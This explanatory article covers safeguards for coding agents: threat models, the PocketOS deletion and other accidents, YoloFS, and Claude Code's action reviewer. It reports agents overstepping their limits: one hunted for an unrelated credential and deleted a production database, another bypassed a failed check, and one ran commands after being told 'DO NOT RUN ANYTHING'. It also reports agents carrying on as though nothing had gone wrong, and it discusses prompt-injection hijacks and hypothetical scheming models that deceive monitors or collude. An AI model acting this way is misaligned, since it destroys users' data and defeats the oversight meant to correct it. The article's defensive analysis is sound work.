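# Designing developer tools on the assumption that a coding agent may be adversarial

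## Three ways a coding agent can do harm, and what safeguards cost

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI model that carries out software tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code in a loop. A programmer describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent works through it on the programmer's own machine or on a server, often with nobody watching each step. An agent that can run commands can also delete a database, publish a password or break a system that other people rely on, so developers and AI companies build safeguards around it. Which safeguards make sense depends on where the harm might come from. The agent may make a mistake, an outsider may trick it, or the model may be working against its user on purpose. Some researchers think designers should plan for this last possibility whether or not they expect it.

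### From a request to a command

A coding agent consists of a model, which only produces text, and a harness, the program that executes the model's tool calls and enforces permissions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and compares the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of Python, gives the model one tool (a command line), and has few safety controls beyond limits on cost and the number of steps. Its reported scores on a standard bug-fixing benchmark are still in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. Most of the extra code in the big products serves other purposes, including safety. An agent can therefore do its job without safeguards, so developers have to decide to add each one, and users then have to put up with it.

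Anthropic's developer documentation goes turn by turn through an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file that handles logins. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model cannot run the tests itself, so it replies with a tool call, a single action for the harness to carry out, in this case the command `npm test`. The harness runs the command and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests to read auth.ts and its test file, and after that requests an edit to auth.ts and a second test run. All three tests pass, the model replies in plain text with no tool call, and the loop ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same process in Codex, where each model response is either a final message or a request for a tool call, and one job can involve hundreds of calls.

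The harness can check a model's request before acting on it. It can run the call at once, refuse it, or show the user a permission prompt, which asks them to approve the action before it runs. Users who tire of approving the same thing can write an allow rule, which lets a class of commands, such as all test runs, through without a prompt. When the harness refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the output, and it typically tries something else or reports that it could not go on. The message helps an agent correct a mistake, but it would also give a hostile agent a hint about what the harness blocks.

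The check matters because the harness normally runs with the user's own privileges. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that the user could run from the terminal, including package managers and system utilities. Repairing auth.ts needed only two files and one command, but the user's account may also hold keys to a company's servers, saved logins and the right to publish code. The harness has these privileges, and the model chooses what to use them on. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, call this a confused-deputy problem, an old computer security term for a program that ends up using its legitimate authority on somebody else's behalf.

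Reading a command before it runs doesn't always reveal what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, a routine instruction to delete old build files and compile the program again. What `make clean` deletes depends on a file inside the project, so the same command can remove a folder of old build files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another.

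A coding agent can also do more harm when the user delegates more to it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI programming tools on six levels of autonomy, from L0, which only completes the line being typed, to L5, which starts tasks by itself. At L3 the tool begins to execute actions, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine. At L4 a person reviews only the finished result, and by then a flaw may have reached shared systems. The same product can operate at different levels, depending on how someone uses it.

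### Accident, hijack, subversion

A threat model is a statement of what a safeguard has to withstand. Three threat models are enough to classify most cases involving coding agents. They differ mainly in what the source of the harm knows about the safeguards and whether it can adapt to them.

Accidental damage is harm from a mistake or from overstepping the request, with no hostile aim. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log in which one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction and another tried to change the structure of a live database. An agent that causes an accident isn't looking for gaps in the safeguards, so accidents are fairly predictable in bulk. If a check catches nine in ten harmful mistakes this month, it will probably catch about nine in ten next month, and the damage falls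 roughly in proportion. However, an agent intent on finishing a task can try to get around a safeguard that blocks it, and Anthropic also records an agent bypassing a failed check before a deployment.

A hijack is harm from prompt injection, where an outsider plants instructions in content the agent reads, redirecting it toward their own goal. Bouras and colleagues describe a hijacked version of the failing-test job. An attacker has tampered with a test so that its output includes an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and the project needs the new one. The attacker made the new key. If the agent puts it into the source code, in an edit that looks like any other, the attacker can forge logins.

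The attacker wrote that notice in advance, and may have installed the same product and tried different wordings until one worked. A catch rate of nine in ten means much less here, because the attacker needs only one attempt that the check misses and has time to search for it. Jha and colleagues report a related criticism of the research, that defences look more robust than they are because researchers test them against attacks that do not adapt. However, the attacker cannot see the session, and often has to guess what project and permissions the text will encounter. The text also has to work on a model that, so far as anyone knows, is still trying to help its user.

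Deliberate subversion is harm from a model that knowingly acts against its user's or operator's wishes. Such a model would see many of the safeguards. Bolin writes, for example, that Codex opens each conversation with a message telling the model which folders it may write to and when it must ask permission. A subversive model could work honestly for months and then act once, at a time it chose. Because one model serves many users, the same intention could be present in many sessions at once.

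*The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, adds that such models would conceal their aims, sabotage the experiments meant to test them and collude with one another. Their failures might also cluster in a short period or a handful of actions, which is a problem for oversight that is too slow or expensive to cover more than a sample. But the essay also says the model would know less about the countermeasures than the people testing them, and would get little practice because a failed attempt could expose it. An outsider writing injections can practise in private without that risk.

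Computer security has long distinguished accidents from malice. *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by Anderson and Needham, compares designing against a hostile opponent to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The ordinary case is Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident. One of the paper's examples is a British bank that put each customer's encrypted PIN on the card without tying it to the account number. Honest customers would never have noticed the flaw, but a criminal used a card-writing machine to put another customer's account number on his own card, then withdrew that customer's money with his own PIN. With a coding agent, the hostile party is either someone who controls some of what the model reads, as in a hijack, or the model itself, as in deliberate subversion.

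Anthropic sorts the causes of dangerous actions into four types, which fit into these three threat models. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes steps the user would not approve, such as using a credential it happened to find. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges the reach of an action, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test one. Both are accidental damage, though more information would prevent many honest mistakes and would probably help less with overeagerness. Prompt injection counts as hijacking, and a misaligned model, one pursuing a goal of its own, counts as deliberate subversion.

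These distinctions affect how far a measurement generalizes. Claude Code has an action reviewer, a separate model that approves or blocks proposed actions in place of the user. When Anthropic launched the reviewer, it wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice, and that it had tuned the reviewer to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had specific examples of those. It also argued that the defence is to block the action, whatever the cause. That is right about any single action, but a success rate measured on accidents may not carry over to an opponent who picks which actions to try.

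Some cases don't fit neatly into one of the three types. Jha and colleagues review attacks that poison a model's training data so that some ordinary feature of code later triggers insecure output. An outsider chooses the aim, but it is built into the model and so present in every session, and a designer would have to treat it much like subversion. Their category of "compromised agents" includes both agents that an attacker has manipulated and agents that are merely unreliable, which is reasonable given how alike the two can look in a log.

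### Planning for a hostile model without believing in one

The control stance means designing safeguards to hold even if the model is deliberately trying to defeat them. Redwood Research contrasts this with alignment, which means making sure the model isn't trying to defeat them. It made the argument for companies that build powerful models and was concerned with catastrophes, such as a model copying itself off its developer's servers, but the idea also applies to more ordinary tools.

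Developers can take this stance without believing that the model is hostile. Redwood Research compares it to the way security-conscious companies treat their staff. Making certain that no employee is working for somebody else is too hard, so the company arranges things to stay safe even if a few are. Good behaviour in testing is weak evidence that a model can be trusted, because a model with something to hide would behave well in testing too. Capabilities are easier to measure, so Redwood proposes that developers use them to decide which models to distrust. It expects control to fail for sufficiently powerful models. Where a test puts the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, Redwood guesses that the real figure is more like 5% to 20%, because the testers may have missed something.

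Bouras and colleagues built a research system called CapScope to defend against hijacks. Before the agent opens any project file, a language model drafts a list of the permissions the job will need, using only the user's request and the names of the files. The harness checks and freezes the list, gives each helper agent only its share, and refuses any call outside it. In tests, the injected action went through in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under three other arrangements. This works because no outsider's text has reached the model when it drafts the list. A designer who assumes that the agent itself may be adversarial would also have to ask whether to trust the model that drafts the list.

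Wu and colleagues likewise leave a hostile model out of their threat model. They test their own reviewer on 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, none of which involves a model that sets out to do harm. Of these tasks, 275 involve planted instructions, 174 involve a mistake by the agent, and 233 involve a user explicitly asking for something that the state of the project shows to be dangerous.

### Safeguards and their friction

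Developers have seven main kinds of safeguard to choose from:

- Permission prompts leave the decision about each action to the user.
- Action reviewers hand that decision to a separate model.
- A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files and networks a process can reach.
- Scoped credentials are keys that open only what a task needs, preferably for a short time.
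- Undo restores an earlier state, usually from a copy that the harness made before a change.
- Monitoring means that people or another model read the record of an agent's actions, as they happen or later.
- Code review puts a finished change in front of a reader before it joins the shared codebase.

Sandboxes and undo features have limits that are easy to overlook. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits. Jha and colleagues point out that a sandbox may not stop an agent from misusing a remote service through valid credentials. Claude Code can undo its edits to files, but according to Anthropic it cannot undo actions on remote databases or deployments.

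Friction is the interruptions, setup, delay, expense and blocked legitimate work that a safeguard imposes on its users. Prompts interrupt users, and sandboxes take work to set up. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. An action reviewer adds some delay and expense to every action it examines. The false positive rate measures blocked work as the share of harmless actions that a safeguard stops. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that get through, and lowering one rate tends to raise the other. Reducing misses doesn't always block much more legitimate work. With CapScope in place, the agent still completed 68 of 75 repairs, against 68 to 72 under the other arrangements, though Bouras and colleagues tried only five small Python tasks.

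Permission prompts also annoy users, who then switch them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Other users keep the prompts but stop reading them. Anthropic published these figures while promoting a replacement for prompts, and some of the sessions may have run in isolated containers, where its documentation accepts skipping them. Even so, many people have chosen to work without the protection.

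Suppose a strict safeguard stops 95% of harmful actions but half its users turn it off, while a milder one stops 80% and everybody keeps it on. If all users face the same risks, the strict safeguard prevents 47.5% of the harm and the milder one prevents 80%. This calculation holds for accidents, but an adversary would look for the 20% of harmful actions that the milder safeguard misses, so that safeguard might prevent very little.

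## PocketOS: an agent deletes a production database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about thirty hours later, when the data was still missing. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database, and was written after Railway had recovered the data. Neither account mentions planted instructions or any sign that the harm was deliberate, so this looks like accidental damage.

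### Nine seconds

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and, without being asked to delete anything, set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send Railway commands on a customer's behalf. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the job.

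Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it also gave full control over the rest of the account. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete a volume. Railway's server carried out the request without requiring confirmation, and nine seconds later the production database, which customers were using, was gone. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked.

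Some retellings get the credential wrong. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an AWS key, which would give access to an Amazon cloud account. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree on many other points, but both describe a Railway token and print the same request to Railway's server.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how narrow the token could have been. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace or a single project, down to one environment within it, but concedes that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick". A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But this token was for managing domains, presumably those of the live service, which would have required access to production.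 Abdelwahab's list mentions limits on what a token may do only for third-party apps that log in through Railway, so a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production volume.

The backups seemed to have been deleted too. According to Crane, Railway stored a volume's backups inside the same volume and warned in its documentation that wiping the volume deletes them. The most recent other copy was three months old. PocketOS restored it, but on Saturday morning rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

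Railway then recovered all of the data. It keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. PocketOS's customers had still lost a weekend, and nobody at PocketOS had known the data could be recovered.

### Who was at fault

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway most and deferred the question of the model's responsibility to a later article. Cursor advertises "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging production systems. PocketOS had also added its own safety rules to the project, and the agent broke them even though they were in its instructions. Crane also cites a December 2025 episode in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. PocketOS was already paying for Anthropic's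 flagship model, so Crane could answer anyone who suggested using a better one.

The agent's written "confession", which lists the rules it broke, got much of the attention. It is decent evidence of what the rules were but weaker evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. Crane draws the more useful lesson from it that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement has to come from the systems the agent connects to.

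Crane criticized Railway for allowing deletion without confirmation, issuing tokens with unrestricted permissions, and keeping backups that were deleted along with the original data. The day before the incident, Railway had promoted a service for connecting AI agents to its platform. Thirty hours after the deletion, it still could not say whether the data could be recovered.

Critics thought Crane had left out PocketOS's own part in the deletion. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* faulted PocketOS for letting the agent work with production-level access instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. Others online asked why a business with paying customers had no recent copy of its data outside its host. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer named sungkhum asked what Railway would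 change. The replies included a remark that anyone who doesn't leave a production key in a random file should be fine, and a wish for keys with narrower scope.

The criticism about backups seems right, since a daily copy held elsewhere would have cost PocketOS little and reduced the loss from three months of records to a day's. The criticism about access is only partly fair, because the job was in staging and Crane didn't know that a token for domains could reach the production database. Railway effectively accepted part of the blame by changing its product. The API used to destroy deleted volumes immediately. It now waits 48 hours, as the dashboard already did, and this protects every customer, including those who never read about token scopes. Railway also delays the deletion of the backups.

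### Two later accidents

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of a database. To compare two versions of that structure, one Prisma command needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from the project's saved history of changes. The agent supplied the live database as the shadow. Prisma reset all 22 tables, and two of them disappeared entirely because the outdated history did not include them.

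The agent noticed within minutes, stopped and told the developer that it was to blame. Backups and other sources supplied most of the lost content, but the developer had to rebuild part of the site. A permission prompt might not have helped, because the command, `prisma migrate diff`, sounds like a harmless comparison, and only one address later in the line made it dangerous.

The accident in September 2026 involved Claude Code on a Windows machine. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the story to a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026) recounts that the developer asked the agent to refresh a mirror (a second copy of the project). The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote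 its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 directory junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there.

The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the other 48,218 were live. It also damaged the hidden `.git` folder, where the version-control program Git stores a project's history on the developer's machine. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the history was unrecoverable, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. A dry run, in which the script only listed the files it was about to delete, would have shown more than seven times as many files as the mirror should have contained.

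Antipov points out that Claude Code's sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux inside Windows. Even a working sandbox would have helped only if the live project had been outside the folders the agent was allowed to change.

### What each remedy would have cost

The same safeguard can be decisive in one of these accidents and useless in another.

| Safeguard | PocketOS, April | Shadow database, July | Windows links, September | Cost in daily work |
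| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow credentials | Prevents it, if the token can only manage domains | Prevents it, if the key opens only a test database | No effect, since the agent used ordinary file access | A separate key for each job, and stalled work when a key lacks a permission |
| Delayed deletion | Reverses it | No effect, since the database survived and only its contents went | Reverses it, but needs a file system that keeps deleted files | Some storage, almost no interruption |
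| Separate backups | Reverse it, up to the last copy | Reverse most of it, as they did | Reverse it, but there was no current copy | Storage, setup and practice at restoring |
| Version control with a remote copy | Restores code, not customer records | Restores code, not site content | Restores the files that Git tracks | Sending changes to the server regularly |

Narrow credentials are the only one of these measures that prevents the harm, but they probably annoy developers the most, because somebody has to predict what each job needs. In July the developer wanted the agent to repair the database's structure and content, so a read-only key, which Antipov lists among the usual recommendations, would have blocked the job. A separate test database fits that case better, but the developer then has to keep it similar to the live one and apply every change twice. Railway's newer connection for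 agents removes some of the work. When logging in through a browser, the user picks which projects the agent may reach, and the resulting tokens expire quickly and are never stored in a file on disk.

Crane had asked for something stricter than delayed deletion, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. But automatic deployment scripts use the same API with nobody present, and a confirmation would stall them. A delay interrupts no one, though somebody has to notice the deletion within two days. Abdelwahab sums up the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". An action reviewer that blocks destructive commands could complement this, since a delay on deleting volumes does not protect against a command that empties a database from inside.

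A later Railway customer ran into that gap. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reported wiping part of a live database with a single command, without having switched on backups. A reply on the forum said there was nothing Railway could do. The customer pointed to the disaster backups that had rescued PocketOS and asked for the case to go to an engineer. Relying on a host's emergency copies is risky because the host keeps them for its own disasters, such as a data centre fire, not for its customers' mistakes.

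Even backups that a customer controls require some care. According to Railway's documentation, restoring a backup removes any newer ones, and a backup can only be restored to the project and environment it came from. A separate option records every change continuously, so the customer can return to a chosen moment and not just to the last snapshot. Keeping a copy with a second company also protects against problems unrelated to AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a $124 billion fund that would have lost everything it kept with Google if it hadn't had a backup elsewhere. In May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Google blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline.

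Version control would have helped the September developer most. Sending changes to a remote server takes seconds, and many programmers do it several times a day. But the remote copy is only safe if the agent cannot delete it too. In one accident in Anthropic's internal log, an agent deleted remote branches.

### A file system with an undo button

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, looked for a remedy that doesn't depend on developers remembering to prepare one. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent with every action approved in advance. They first collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness that nobody had yet shown to cause damage.

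Among the 207 cases of harm or demonstrated attack, 44% involved an agent overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42%, the damage reached beyond the project folder. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were permanent, 31% were easy to repair and 29% took substantial effort to repair. In 68% of the cases where the report recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. People are more likely to post about a disaster than a near miss, so these figures describe published failures and don't measure how often agents fail.

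Failures of the harness contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, failures of the model to 168, and failures of user review to 105, with some reports counted more than once. Of the 168 reports involving model failures, 130 involved an action that didn't match what the user wanted, and only 21 involved prompt injection. In 80 cases, users had approved everything in advance. Filters that check a command's wording often failed, partly because many different commands can have the same effect. Zhong and colleagues conclude that protection should act on files, where the effects occur.

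YoloFS is a software layer between the agent and the real files on a Linux machine. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS just marks it as absent. The agent sees a disk with its changes applied, while the user's real files stay as they were. The agent cannot commit its changes. At the end, the user reviews a list of everything added, changed, deleted or renamed, and either commits the changes or discards them.

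YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command affected. If the agent sees something wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. A snapshot is only a marker in a log of changes, plus a rule that later edits go into fresh copies, so hundreds of snapshots don't slow ordinary work. The log also keeps abandoned attempts, which the user can inspect later.

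Git offers some of this, but it covers only selected files within a project, and developers often configure it to ignore the large and sensitive ones. It also stores its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can damage, as the September accident showed.

To test whether agents would use the undo feature, Zhong and colleagues built 11 small projects in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. A code formatter, for example, also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11. Codex asked the user for permission to run the commands outside its sandbox, but its prompts did not reveal the hidden effects. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 without being told to look for trouble. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to a new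 folder and deleted the original, and the agent saw the deletion but took it for normal deployment.

In those three cases the changes were still waiting for the user's review, and Zhong and colleagues count the harm as prevented in all 11. That count is a little generous, because no human reviewers took part and the changes that fooled the agent were plausible enough that a hurried person might also accept them. The projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to notice, but it may not be in a list of several thousand files.

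The team measured friction with 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file, some inside the project folder and some outside it. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 without it, 1.3 for GitHub's Copilot and 2.2 for Google's Gemini. Codex also averaged 0.4 interruptions per task, and it completed every task.

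Most of the saving came from work inside the project, where YoloFS never needs to ask because the user can undo everything. However, the count covers only the times the agent had to wait for the user, not the time spent on the final review. The simulated user also approved every request and ticked "don't ask again" wherever possible. YoloFS added negligible computing delay. In a test on the Linux kernel source code, the only slowdown was 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

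YoloFS could not have reversed any of the three accidents as they happened. It runs only on Linux, so it would not have worked in the September case. It protects files on the user's machine, but the April and July deletions took place in databases that other companies hosted. Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and cloud services could adopt the same principles. Railway's 48-hour delay is a simple version of one of them.

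A file system can undo a deletion by restoring the contents it kept, but it has no control over a copy that has been sent elsewhere, perhaps to an attacker's server. YoloFS therefore treats reading differently from writing. Users set rules for particular files and folders. When a process tries to open a file that no rule allows or denies, such as a private key in the home folder, YoloFS pauses the process and prompts the user. If nobody answers in time, it denies access. The prompt shows the file's name, which is easier to judge than a long command, and the answer applies to any command that tries to open that file.

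A rule of that kind on the file holding PocketOS's token could have stopped the agent before it contacted Railway. But once a user allows a program to read a file, YoloFS does not control where the program sends the contents. Canceling a leaked key and issuing a new one prevents further use but does not undo what the thief has already done with it, and leaked customer records cannot be replaced this way.

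## Claude Code: replacing permission prompts with an action reviewer

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval to edit a file, run a command or use the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company chose this design because most users were developers, who could read a shell command and judge its risk. Within weeks, users stopped paying attention to what they approved, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic first added a sandbox, which cut permission prompts by 84%. On 25 March 2026, it described a bigger change called auto mode, which hands most of these decisions to an action reviewer. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

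### How people used the prompts

In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. But when Claude Code presented a plan for a whole job, users rejected it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people think about plans but approve prompts without much thought.

The approval rate alone doesn't show that users are inattentive. Most commands an agent proposes are harmless, so a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, that user would approve 99%. The comparison with plans is also weaker than it looks. The option for rejecting a plan in Claude Code is labeled "No, keep planning", and people can choose it simply because they want a different design.

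Plans also give people more information for deciding what to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey of approval interfaces, ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things to show a user for approval, and a raw one-line command as the least. Thirty-one of the file-damage reports collected by Zhong and colleagues involved prompts that showed a command without its effects.

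What people do to avoid the prompts is stronger evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions start without prompts, and Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of users have written allow rules, with 5% allowing any shell command and another 43% allowing anything run through an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter rule is nearly as broad as a rule allowing any shell command, because a Python program can delete files, contact servers and start other programs. If both figures are shares of all users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

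*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They still supervise it by watching for signs that it has gone off track, which works for slow mistakes but would have done little at PocketOS, where a single request deleted the database.

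*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and compares two safeguards for the same agent. One refers five actions a day to a person and the other refers five hundred. The second nominally provides more oversight, but the outcome is worse because the person stops reading the requests. On this view, a designer should ask a person about only some of the actions that seem risky, and has to find another check for the rest.

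### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Actions in the first tier run immediately. They include actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that the user's allow rules cover. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review, but it keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run `npm test`.

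The second tier is edits to files inside the project folder, which also run without review because the user can inspect them later through version control. The third tier is everything else, including shell commands, web requests, tools from other providers and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. Only these actions go to the action reviewer. In the earlier example of repairing auth.ts, reading the file belongs to the first tier and editing it to the second, while running the tests goes to the reviewer unless an allow rule covers it. The current version has exceptions, such as certain protected files inside the project that the agent cannot edit without review.

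The reviewer starts with a fast filter that reads the session and, without reasoning first, answers yes or no to whether the action should be blocked. The filter is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it answers no, the action runs. Otherwise, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. This second stage is slower and uses more compute, but most actions never reach it. It can also reuse most of the computation from the first stage, because only the final instruction differs.

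The reviewer must determine what an action would actually do and whether the user authorized it. It is instructed to treat a chain of commands as one action and to judge a script by its contents. A request authorizes only what the user asked for, not what the agent chose by itself. "Clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order. The default rules block more than twenty kinds of action, including mass deletion in cloud storage, production deployments and searching through stored credentials for one that works.

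The PocketOS agent searched for a credential in this way before it deleted the database, although it was running in Cursor, which does not use Claude Code's reviewer. Anthropic's incident log describes a similar case, in which an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. OpenAI has since added a comparable reviewer to Codex, which Barbaste and colleagues found in the source code.

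### What the reviewer reads

In the March design, the reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes everything else the agent wrote and all tool output.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. An agent might claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that the files were definitely its own, either because it is overeager and believes this or because it is subversive and wants to deceive the reviewer. Anthropic also withholds tool output, to protect the reviewer from instructions that an outsider has planted in a file or web page. The agent still needs that output, so a separate scanner checks it first and adds a warning if it looks like an attempted hijack.

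Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer different inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool output made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the longer record is harder to read and contains more of the agent's own framing. The reviewer missed the fewest overeager actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

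If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer's restricted view prevents it from telling whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. A reviewer might have had the same difficulty in the July accident with the shadow database, because it might not have recognized the live database's address without reading the project's configuration.

Anthropic has since expanded the reviewer's context somewhat to include the project's standing instructions to the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, such as `git reset --hard`, the harness also checks for unsaved work and shows the reviewer the result.

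Withholding the explanations fits the control stance because it doesn't rely on the agent being honest. A block rule could still stop an action by a model that hid its motives. But the reviewer is by default another Claude model, Sonnet 5, so a designer who takes the control stance would have to consider whether it shares the agent's flaws or would collude with it.

### After a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The refusal includes a reason, which in most sessions is just the name of the rule. The agent can therefore usually recover from a wrongful block with one retry, and the session continues. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to put the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked this, and the user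 decided what to do next.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to ordinary permission prompts. In unattended runs, where nobody can answer a prompt, the March version ended the run at that limit, while the current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue. The change keeps a few false alarms from stopping a long overnight job, but it removes a limit on how many times an unwatched agent can attempt blocked actions.

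A user can lift many of the blocks by approving the specific action in the conversation. Writing "you can force-push" is not enough, because the user must also name the branch whose history the agent may overwrite. Each approval normally covers one action. Users can also set limits in the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. Because the limit exists only in the conversation, it can be lost when the harness shortens a long session to save space. For a firm guarantee, the documentation recommends a deny rule, which the harness enforces in every mode.

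### The March results

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, used to measure false positives. The second was 52 real overeager actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

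| Test set | Errors after the fast filter | Errors after both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 ordinary calls | 850 wrongly blocked (8.5%) | 40 wrongly blocked (0.4%) |
| 52 overeager actions | 3 or 4 missed (6.6%) | 9 missed (17%) |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | 18 missed (1.8%) | 57 missed (5.7%) |

The second stage removes about 810 false alarms from the ordinary traffic. In exchange, it lets through five or six more of the overeager actions and 39 more of the leaks. (6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, so that figure may be an average over several runs.)

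Nine misses out of 52 is too small a sample to estimate the miss rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) for actions like these runs from about 9% to 30%. For the synthetic leaks the interval is much narrower, about 4.4% to 7.3%, but it applies only to leaks generated in the same way.

The 52 actions are also an unusual sample because each was included after somebody noticed it. The set therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a reviewer might also find harder to catch. Some actions were included because an employee refused them, so people using the old prompts did stop some dangerous actions.

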